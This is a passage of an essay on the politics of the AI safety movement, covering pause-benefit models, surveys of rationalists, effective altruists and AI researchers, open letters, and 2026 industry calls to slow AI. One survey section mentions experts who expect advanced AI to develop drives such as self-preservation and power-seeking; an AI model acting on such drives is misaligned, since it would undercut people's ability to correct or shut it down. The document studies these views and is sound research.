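Nobody has measured how much a month of delay improves safety, although all the arguments for a pause depend on it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator could promise without knowing this. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling of roughly 1%, and to delay each advance by no more than a year so that a rival country doesn't catch up. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without new safety research. Researchers would have to halve its danger almost six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months.

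The regulator can keep both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. One way is to put all computing power into safety first, then follow the original development path late. Because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips to follow that path, instead of half, and can use some of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which Gan shows this works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These are estimates of what a delay could achieve if the group's guesses are right.

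Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger also depends on market structure, resource limits and the institutions that govern the race. A single careful planner could develop the same technology at a very different speed from several frightened rivals.

| Input | Answer that favours speed | Answer that favours caution |
|---|---|---|
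| Chance of catastrophe from AI | Very low (Barnett) | Close to certain without a ban (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
| What a delay of up to a year buys | Little, since people learn by using AI (Barnett) | A fall from 75% risk to 8% (Gan's scenario) |
| Whose lives count | People alive now (Bostrom's 2026 paper) | Everyone who might ever live (Bostrom's 2003 paper) |
| Can specialised AI deliver most of the benefits? | No (Barnett) | Yes, for many of them (Grace) |

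Favouring growth in general is consistent with favouring caution on AI if AI is unusually dangerous relative to its benefits, if delay makes it safer, and if governments can slow it without slowing everything else. The last condition may become harder to meet as AI systems do more of the world's research, because rules that slow AI will increasingly slow progress in medicine and energy too. An AI pause would then be closer to the general slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against.

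Few people form their views by choosing a value for *γ*, though, and the same position can come from very different beliefs. Collier fears AI without being a longtermist. An investor who opposes a pause may think the risk is tiny, or that a large risk is worth taking for a chance of living for centuries. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. People can also pick a probability to suit a policy they already wanted, and the equations work the same whether or not the number is sincere.

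The models are even weaker evidence of anyone's views on the state. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, *x* can fall because a government bans a dangerous process or because somebody pays for better disease detection, and the mathematics is the same. A libertarian and a social democrat could therefore agree on every parameter and still disagree about who should be in charge of safety.

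## Surveys and interviews: political identity and policy preferences

Effective altruists and LessWrong readers have been surveying themselves for more than a decade. The results help show whether the writers' views are typical, because a loud minority can give a very wrong idea of a group. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) gives an example from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, where the comments seemed to fill with people demanding the toughest possible punishments whenever he covered crime. But 5,975 readers took the survey, and 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

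Surveys have a different weakness because their respondents are volunteers and nobody has a membership list to compare them with. The people who run the survey of effective altruists say they can't tell how representative it is, and suspect that it misses people only loosely involved.

### Political labels

That survey had 2,078 respondents in 2024. About 70% put themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right. Another 7.3% chose "libertarian", which was offered as an alternative to the left-right scale.

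LessWrong's census uses a list of political labels instead, and libertarians make up a much larger share of its respondents. They were the largest group in 2022, according to *2022 Survey Results*. Liberals overtook them in 2023 and stayed ahead in 2024.

| Survey | Respondents | Largest group | Libertarian | Conservative or right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | Left or centre-left, 70% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
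| LessWrong, 2022 | 186 | Libertarian, 33.9% | 33.9% | 1.8% |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 | Liberal, 32.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| LessWrong, 2024 | 279 | Liberal, 36.4% | 27.5% | 5.0% |

The organiser thought the 2022 form had distorted the result by mistakenly letting people write in their own label, which may have taken votes from the liberals. But only ten people ended up under "other", and the libertarians led by eleven, so they would have come first even if all ten had chosen "liberal". Chance is a simpler explanation, since only 165 people answered the question and a lead of eleven could easily be random. The order may have changed again in the next round after 2024, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), which closed in January 2026 with an analysis planned for later that month.

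"Libertarian" therefore describes a large minority on LessWrong and a small one among effective altruists. This is unsurprising, since LessWrong grew out of the Extropians' circle and effective altruism grew out of campaigns to give money to the poor. Even on LessWrong, about seven in ten respondents chose another label in 2024. The census also provides little support for JWS's picture of a libertarian hive in the San Francisco Bay Area. When the organiser of the 2023 round counted only Americans, the share of libertarians fell and the share of social democrats rose, but this comparison covered the whole country, so it doesn't rule out a libertarian cluster in the Bay Area.

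Effective altruists have become less libertarian since the early surveys, and lately they have been moving from the left towards the centre-left. About 40% fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022, and one reader suspected that left-wingers had quit over the movement's scandals. The survey team checked this by tracking individuals between rounds. People on the left were only slightly more likely to drop out (77%) than people on the centre-left (73%) or libertarians (72%). Among those on the left who returned, 27% had moved to the centre-left. Very few moved further, and of the 574 returning respondents who had started on the left, centre-left or centre, seven had become libertarians.

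Neither survey sampled AI safety advocates specifically. Effective altruists include people who work on malaria or factory farming and have no particular view of AI. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 24% of respondents said they belonged to the AI alignment community, 29% said "sorta", and nearly half said no.

### What the labels leave out

Left and right mostly describe what people think about redistribution and social questions, so these labels don't settle someone's views on regulation or technology. A progressive can want high taxes on the rich but fewer state restrictions on building flats, while a conservative can want low taxes and a ban on gene editing. Labels also vary in meaning between countries, and about half of LessWrong's respondents live outside the United States. In much of Europe, a "liberal" is someone who favours free markets.

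The finding that 70% of effective altruists lean left is evidence against the idea that they are libertarians who make an exception for AI regulation. It doesn't show whether they think drug regulators are too slow or whether they support nuclear power.

In 2022, LessWrong's organisers asked survey respondents to rate several policies from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint. Respondents averaged 2.7 on taxes, where 1 meant lower and 5 higher, and 2.8 on the minimum wage. Their views were stronger on immigration, where they averaged 4.1 in favour of openness, and on a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, which averaged 3.7. Although libertarians were the largest group that year, the typical respondent wanted slightly lower taxes and a large new welfare programme. Some libertarians support a basic income as a replacement for other benefits, but people who want the state to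 do as little as possible would be unlikely to produce these averages.

The same respondents doubted the stagnation thesis, rating it 2.4 out of 5 on average, with at least half choosing 1 or 2. This is evidence against the assumption that rationalists share the progress movement's main reason for distrusting regulators. Respondents' expectations about AI may explain their doubt. The median respondent expected the singularity in about 2043, and people who expect machines to transform the world within twenty years are unlikely to think that progress has stalled.

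The 2023 LessWrong census contains better evidence for the techno-optimist description. About 400 people rated their agreement with a list of statements, again from 1 to 5. They strongly agreed that genetically modified crops would make farming more effective (an average of 4.6) and mostly disagreed that the government knows how to balance costs and benefits (2.0). Chau named fear of modified crops as an earlier case of the panic he sees in AI safety, but the respondents clearly agree with him about the crops.

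People can think badly of the government's judgement without opposing regulation, however. Many socialists would say that governments weigh costs and benefits badly because they listen to business. The average response to the statement that regulation makes financial markets work well and fairly was 2.8, close to neutral. In 2024, 61% of those who answered thought power should be more dispersed and 8% thought it should be more centralised, but a person can want to disperse the power of companies as well as that of the state.

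### What alignment researchers want

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruiting nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong. The three work at AE Studio, a technology company that does its own alignment research, and they gave $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible response. The sample included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and several independent groups, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Most respondents were under 30, and the great majority were men.

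About 55% of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative. Many of the rest wrote in their own labels. On a questionnaire about moral values, the researchers scored low on respect for tradition and high on compassion. Their scores for liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to excessive government control, formed roughly a bell curve that leaned slightly towards freedom, whereas the scores of a libertarian community would have clustered at the top of the scale.

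More than 60% of respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development," a share that Berg and colleagues summarized as roughly two thirds. This is the clearest figure available for what safety researchers wanted in early 2024, but researchers could agree with the statement whether they hoped companies would agree to stop or wanted a law. Berg and colleagues noticed this gap and suggested asking how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause.

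Berg and colleagues also trained a random forest, a type of prediction model, to predict each person's answers from their personality and moral scores. Liberty was the most useful score for predicting answers to the statement about pausing. They say that this makes sense, but they don't say whether people who valued liberty more were more or less supportive of a pause. The random forest's ranking doesn't show this, because it measures only how much each score helps the prediction.

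If researchers who value liberty highly were less supportive of a pause, which seems more likely, that would be a problem for the techno-optimist description. If people set aside their usual distrust of the state when the subject is AI, their general views about liberty should have little effect on their views of a pause. Lower support among those who value liberty would suggest that many researchers bring their ordinary politics to AI, as other people do. Berg and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone can check, though a sample of 125 would leave some doubt about the answer.

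The researchers also misjudged one another's views. They predicted that their colleagues would see safety research and work on more capable AI as incompatible, but most didn't. They also thought the field expected human-level AI within five years, but most of its members did not. Much of what people say about the typical safety advocate comes from insiders such as Justen and Toner, and these results are a reason to treat their descriptions with caution, even when they are honest.

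### Two small polls on speed

In 2025 users of the Effective Altruism Forum tried to measure the same thing in more detail, because critics were accusing the community both of wanting to speed up AI and of wanting to stop it permanently. A poll on the forum offered 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. It drew 39 votes. The person who ran it reported percentages, which correspond to the vote counts below.

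| Position | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 10 | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 8 | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 12 | 31% |
| Neutral: no regulation and no subsidy | 2 | 5% |
| Speed up AI in a safer American lab | 2 | 5% |

Nine in ten voters wanted some restriction, but fewer than four in ten wanted to pause immediately or never build AGI. One voter who chose the neutral position said this was temporary. Today's systems seemed to them about as risky as smartphones, but they thought liability rules would make sense once AI agents got much better. A neutral vote like this reflects the voter's view of when to regulate as much as their view of regulation itself.

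A second question, with 27 votes, was about what individuals may do. Between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those would accept a job making the models more capable. About a quarter thought it wrong to invest in AI, and 7% thought it wrong to use AI at all. People who want the state to slow a technology down often see little wrong with using it or even helping to build it.

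On LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* let about 30 people vote on each position separately, so they could support several at once. Its summary gives the results in words:

- The strongest support was for pausing now if every country did the same.
- Support was also strong for heavy regulation that made progress very slow, for a pause after a major disaster, and for a pause if AI began to speed up AI research greatly.
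- Support was moderate for shutting AI down for decades, until something changed radically.
- Support was close to zero for a pause by one country alone, for a ban on AI agents, and for a pause in response to mass unemployment.
- Voters strongly opposed never building AGI.

These voters would slow AI to prevent a catastrophe but had little interest in slowing it to save jobs. Losing jobs is still the most familiar reason for disliking a new technology, and the original Luddites broke machines to protect their livelihoods. The voters also wanted somebody to build AGI eventually. Together, these answers fit the techno-optimist description better than anything in the larger surveys.

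Thirty or forty volunteers are not a representative sample of a movement, however. People with strong views are more likely to vote in a poll about those views, and anyone on either forum could see which accusations the poll was meant to answer. The positions in the Effective Altruism Forum poll also don't form a clear scale. A pause after a disaster counted as more restrictive than a ban on training above a certain size, although the ban would take effect first. Both polls show that certain combinations of views exist, but they are nearly useless for estimating how common those combinations are.

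### The wider profession

Most AI researchers are not part of the safety community, so they make a useful comparison. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

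| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Safety researchers | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |

The percentages imply that only eight safety researchers answered this question, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Still, the few respondents who wanted AGI never to exist were academics and industry staff. Accelerationists were a minority even in industry, where only about a third of respondents wanted to go as fast as possible.

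Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The first group wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek things like power and survival.

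Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining their concepts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the disagreement could cause the gap in knowledge as well as result from it. Either way, the experts seem to be arguing about what AI systems will be like. Field didn't ask about governments, and an expert could fall into either cluster whether they like or dislike governments.

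The camps hardly differed on one statement, that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Only 17% of respondents agreed, and on average the industry staff disagreed more strongly than the safety researchers did. Andreessen's view that safety is an excuse for obstruction appears to be rare among people who build the technology, at least among those willing to take a survey about it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much bigger study, compared AI researchers with the public. In the summer of 2024, the team invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses from at least 92 countries. The data on the public came from 2023 surveys in Britain, so the two groups differ in nationality and survey date as well as profession.

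The researchers were far more positive about AI than the public. 87% of them thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% said that AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

The researchers were still open to rules. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do, and only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which both AI experts and the American public wanted more regulation. It seems normal in the field to be enthusiastic about a technology and also want it regulated, as Yglesias's example of electricity would suggest. Safety advocates who hold both views are unusual only in how drastic their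 proposed rules are.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The researchers see these results as a corrective to the safety community's focus on long-term dangers.

The result partly depends on the question. When asked an open question about a single worry, people name whatever is most on their minds, and someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may still worry more about fake news this year. In other surveys, people answer very differently when asked about catastrophe directly. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and Field reports that about 40% of respondents to an earlier survey of conference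 authors put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that earlier survey because it treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge. Their criticism is fair, but the answers to their own question show only that few researchers organise their thinking around the danger, unlike the safety community, and not that researchers think it is small.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely than those who don't to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and to want AI as quickly as possible. Among the Extropians, too, belief in powerful AI led some people to worry about it and others to want it sooner.

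All of these answers are from 2024 or earlier, and AI has since become far more capable. A researcher who thought in 2024 that AGI was hype may now have a different opinion about how fast to build it.

### What safety experts regret

Interviews can show why people hold a view, which the surveys mostly can't. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of the research organisation FAR AI. McLean chose them for variety of opinion, background and seniority, but also because they were easy to reach. MIRI, the group most associated with stopping AI, is not represented because nobody there was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

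One question was whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine people said that it relied too much on abstract theory and eight that it was too insular. Three said that it had neglected public opinion and policy, and three that campaigning for a pause was a mistake. One person supported a pause. McLean points out that these numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

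Jamie Bernardi, one of the three who regretted the neglect of policy, blamed a general mistrust of governments in rationalist circles. This is direct testimony for the techno-optimist description from someone who disapproves of the attitude. But Bernardi also blamed doubts that people can solve coordination problems and a dislike of consensus views. Someone who doubts that the United States and China would ever agree on anything need not object to regulation at home.

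Elmore, the PauseAI organiser, offered a less flattering explanation. Elmore suspected that people in AI safety wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed technical work, and had persuaded themselves that doing what interested them was the best way to save the world. If that is right, the community went years without a policy programme more because of its members' interests than because of their ideology. It would also help to explain why many of them took up policy so quickly once it became fashionable.

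The case against a pause came mainly from Nora Belrose, who made three predictions about it:

1. Alignment research would get worse, because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models.
2. AI would improve more abruptly once the pause ended.
3. Work on more capable systems would move to places with looser rules.

Only the last of these is a typical complaint about regulation, and it concerns where the work would go rather than the freedom to do it. Ben Cottier shared the worry that national rules might put reckless countries ahead, but he still wanted more research on how an international watchdog could detect the training of large models.

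The two complaints about politics are compatible, since someone can believe both that the community should have gone to governments years earlier and that a pause is the wrong thing to ask for. When McLean asked what might prevent a disaster, sensible regulation was among the most common answers, along with technical solutions and a stronger safety culture among AI researchers. Most of these people were concerned with which rules to have, not whether to have any. Evan Hubinger, for example, complained that Conjecture, an AI company that campaigns on safety, argued against sensible proposals because they didn't go far enough.

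The interviews are in some tension with AE Studio's survey, in which more than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI. This may be partly because a researcher can want every laboratory to stop and still think it unwise to campaign for that, since demanding it makes the field look extreme. Two of McLean's themes, bad messaging and pushing weird views, suggest that appearances mattered a good deal to the experts interviewed.

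*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the community from outside. O'Donovan and colleagues cite it for the claim that AI safety puts existential, long-term and speculative risks ahead of more immediate and unequally distributed ones. This is a serious criticism of the field's priorities, and McLean heard a milder version from two interviewees who thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. But it doesn't help to choose between the two popular descriptions of the community, because a Luddite and a techno-optimist could both rank extinction above bias.

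### Asking the same people about everything

None of these surveys asked the same people about housing, drug approval, nuclear power and AI. The 2023 LessWrong census came closest because it included statements on genetically modified crops and on the government's judgement, but its published averages can't show whether the people who like modified crops are the same people who want to restrain AI.

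Survey averages can mislead because they don't show how many people hold a particular combination of views. If 60% of safety advocates wanted looser planning rules and 60% wanted strict limits on frontier AI, the share who wanted both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. At the low end, most of the community would belong to two factions that disagree on both issues, and only 20% would fit the techno-optimist description.

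A better survey would ask each respondent whether the government should make each of several specific things easier, make it harder, or leave the rules as they are, since each view predicts a different set of answers. The items could include a block of flats near a railway station, a medicine that another rich country has already approved, a new reactor design, and an AI model more capable than any that exists. Adding gain-of-function research, where a failure could also affect everyone, would test whether the exception for AI follows from a principle.

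| View | Flats, medicines and reactors | Gain-of-function research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes technology in general | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Makes an exception on principle | Easier | Harder | Harder |
| Makes an exception for AI only | Easier | Easier or no change | Harder |
| Opposes most regulation | Easier | Easier | Easier |

People who trust regulators would probably give mixed answers in the first column, perhaps wanting more flats but stricter tests for medicines. To tell them apart from people who dislike technology, the survey would also have to ask how much good each invention is likely to do.

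The questions about AI would need more detail than AE Studio's. They should separate a pause that companies agree on from one that a law imposes, and a national law from a treaty. Respondents should also estimate the chance of catastrophe. Barnett and Yudkowsky might answer every question about flats and reactors identically and differ on AI only because they expect different things from it. Their politics would then have little to do with the dispute.

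Recruitment matters as much as wording. A survey link posted on LessWrong may miss the policy staff who write bills and brief legislators. A better survey would invite everyone on the staff lists of safety organisations, a sample of AI researchers and some declared accelerationists, and would report how many refused. The answers would have to be anonymous, since Alexander removed some political answers from his readers' survey before releasing the data because they might have got people into trouble.

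None of this would need a long questionnaire, but the existing surveys have little space. The effective altruists' survey rotates its questions on politics, religion and diet from year to year for lack of room. When a reader asked for more detailed political questions, the team agreed that they would be interesting and said an extra survey might include them. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* cut the previous year's questions about language models. Its organiser had been told that a survey should have no more than about 70 questions.

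## Open letters and the camps inside the movement

People can lose friends or a job for signing an open letter, whereas survey answers are usually anonymous. Since 2023, campaigners have published three well-known open letters about the dangers of AI. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the mildest one, but not the one whose demands would have stopped their main project.

| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
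|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Role for government | A moratorium if companies don't stop quickly, and new regulators | None stated | None stated, though "prohibition" suggests a law |
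| Some of the signers | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |

### What the letters asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, called on governments to set up regulators for AI, track large stocks of computing power, support auditing and certification, make developers liable for harm, and pay for safety research. People who generally distrust regulators would object to much of this, so the signers either didn't share that distrust or set it aside for AI.

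The institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was friendlier to technology than the letter's title suggests. It wrote that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI", and said the pause did not apply to AI development in general. A footnote listed other things that society has held back: human cloning, inherited changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Holding back gain-of-function research fits the principle of refusing to risk irreversible harm. Inherited changes to DNA are a stranger example for this movement to choose, because Yudkowsky hopes to make people smarter and genetics is an obvious way to try.

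The Center for AI Safety asked for much less two months later. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't propose a specific policy, so signers might have wanted anything from a worldwide ban to just a larger research budget.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is much more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI will be safe and under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. The statement's introduction says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

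The signers included Prince Harry, the Pope's AI adviser and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A group that broad must include people with very different opinions of modern technology, so their signatures are weak evidence of how safety advocates see technology in general. The Future of Life Institute has counted about 134,000 signatures on the 2025 statement and 32,000 on the pause letter, but these totals don't help much either, because members of the public can sign as well as experts.

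### Why people didn't sign

Tegmark says that he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. They included Altman and Amodei, who had signed the sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, and Musk, who had signed the pause letter but now ran his own AI company, xAI. Money is one obvious explanation. The extinction sentence committed companies to nothing, so signing it didn't show what Altman and Amodei would give up to prevent extinction.

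Others had different reasons for not signing. An employee of a leading AI company told Tegmark that he would have signed the 2025 statement if he weren't worried about his career. Someone at OpenAI replied that colleagues who signed would not be harmed at work, and invited anyone with doubts to get in touch. Other commenters pointed out that nobody could guarantee this in the future or at a person's next employer.

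The OpenAI employee wouldn't sign either, but because of objections to a ban rather than career concerns. The employee argued that people don't agree on what superintelligence is or how developing it differs from developing AI in general, and that a ban would encourage companies and countries to work in secret. The same person wanted thoughtful regulation and thought transparency was crucial, so the refusal to sign did not reflect opposition to regulation.

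One person who had signed the 2023 sentence liked the 2025 statement's condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support. They listed things that were widely unpopular at first but clearly good, including the smallpox vaccine, seat belts, cars and microwave ovens. They are a very good example of the techno-optimist described earlier, because they would have happily signed a ban on unsafe superintelligence but didn't want a public vote to decide which technologies people may have.

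Mowshowitz signed the 2023 sentence and the 2025 statement but not the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he writes that he was wrong to be glad the letter existed. Opponents have used it for years to claim that anyone worried about AI must have wanted a pause in 2023. He reads the 2025 statement as a rule against projects that might plausibly create a superintelligence, not as a pause on ordinary AI.

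Dean Ball read the same two conditions very differently. He thought enforcing them would require a global body with enormous power, and he couldn't see how existing research could continue until somebody had proved it safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply read "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had assumed the organisers added the conditions to please people like Ball.

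Tegmark answered that campaigners could demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". One of his supporters said that the statement didn't have to mean a law, because scientists had agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1975 without one. If some signers read it that way, signing a call for a "prohibition" doesn't prove that someone wants the state involved.

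### Racing safely or not racing

Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, argues that the statement exposed a split in the movement. People in his Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first, and safely. People in Camp B think racing to build it is a mistake, because it could lead to extinction, tyranny or a world in which humans have no power. He says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards.

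Tegmark's model for those standards is the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps medicines off the market until they have passed clinical trials. Accelerationists often cite slow drug approval as proof that regulation kills people, and a libertarian who made an exception for AI would be unlikely to choose this agency as a model. Tegmark is optimistic about technology and expects controllable AI tools to cure diseases and make people more productive. But he thinks AI is unusual in lacking the kind of rules that apply to aircraft and even restaurants, and he wants it regulated as other industries are. Mowshowitz and the libertarians, by contrast, support regulating AI as an exception to their usual views.

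Many who replied accepted that the disagreement was real but disliked being asked to pick a side. One worried that AI would become a matter of identity, as climate change did in the United States, where this led more people to doubt the science even as the evidence for it grew. Another answered that people whose plan might kill everyone are doing more than expressing a view, and that the movement should stop pretending otherwise.

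Others said they belonged to neither camp. Some wanted to fund both alignment research and efforts to stop the race, because they didn't know which would work. A critic called this third group fake and said nearly everyone who claimed to be in it supported racing in practice. A defender pointed to Open Philanthropy, which had paid for both technical research and diplomatic work that might lead to international agreements. Another commenter favoured worldwide coordination but thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Voters in the LessWrong poll took a similar view of countries.

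Camp B also contains people who would never allow superintelligence and people who would allow it once it was safe. Several commenters thought the distinction made no practical difference yet, because both groups want a moratorium first. One said they knew of nobody in the "never" group, and others suggested the protest organisation Stop AI and Émile Torres, the critic of the safety community who has called for a halt to technological innovation. If regular LessWrong readers struggle to name people who would permanently refuse the technology, such people are probably rare there.

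### When the companies asked for a slower pace

Within a year, Tegmark's description of Camp A became harder to apply. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, though not to slow it yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Their staff could therefore sign without much fear for their careers. Tegmark's nervous employee did not have an employer's backing, so the difference between the two letters partly reflects what employers were willing to support.

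On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the development of the most advanced models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Musk and Altman had both declined to sign the 2025 statement.

Amodei wants much more than voluntary commitments. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he called for government regulation and listed agreements that rival countries could make, from the easiest to the hardest:

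1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.
4. Substantially limit the overall pace of AI development, or even pause it.

But he still reasons as if AI development were a race, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise China will overtake them. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Both men now want binding rules, which Tegmark associated with Camp B, but both also intend to keep building AI.

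They had practical reasons to say so. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture. OpenAI did postpone its stock market listing, and Altman cited safety work as the reason, which is a stronger signal than an endorsement on social media.

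### What each group wants from government

MIRI makes the largest demand, an international halt to AI development. A critic who placed himself in Tegmark's Camp A complained that Yudkowsky's plan ignores how politics works and would need a treaty far broader than any in existence, while Russia is at war and China threatens Taiwan. He would have found a proposal modelled on an existing arms control deal more persuasive. PauseAI also wants a moratorium, but it is a protest group that tries to build public pressure. It regards Stop AI as an ally until a moratorium exists, at which point the two groups could disagree about it.

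Safety staff at AI companies mostly want rules they can work under. Justen sets out the case for working at these companies, which is that only a company with the most advanced models can do some of the necessary research, shame its competitors into making stronger commitments, and warn governments when something starts to go wrong. That argument gives staff a reason to support testing and monitoring, and to be wary of a ban that would force their employer out of the AI business. Many people in Yudkowsky's circle think the argument is an excuse.

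Coefficient Giving's network of policy organisations is close to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Many of the policy groups it funds support transparency, safety research and keeping advanced chips out of China. Landau-Taylor observes that other parts of the movement would prefer conciliation with China and a treaty. Some advocates want the law to require models to pass safety tests, while others call such tests "safetywashing" because passing them would wrongly suggest that current methods can control a superintelligence.

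Academic researchers have no common programme. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the 2025 statement, but many of their colleagues doubt that human-level AI is close. Justen doesn't count academics as a tribe because they lack a shared ideology about AI's future. The pause letter angered some researchers who were already working on AI's social harms. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, they objected that it paid too much attention to speculative risks and ignored the damage AI companies were already doing. Yet the first work cited in the Future of Life Institute's letter was a paper on those harms by Timnit Gebru and others. These critics disagreed with the letter about which dangers mattered most, and many of them wanted regulation too.

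### Did the movement speed AI up?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor accuses the movement of causing the race it fears. He argues that it inspired ambitious people to build superintelligence by telling them it was possible and would be supremely powerful. DeepMind got early money from Thiel, then a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and from Jaan Tallinn, the rationalists' most important donor. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter about AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat. Anthropic's founders cited the rationalists' ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI, and soon raised $500 million from FTX, the company run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then effective altruism's second-largest donor.

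Landau-Taylor says this was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might start an arms race, and both agreed it was entirely plausible. Critics on the left who share Émile Torres's views make a similar complaint, and Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) called the people warning of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions. Some leading safety advocates have accepted part of the blame, saying they regret helping to launch these companies.

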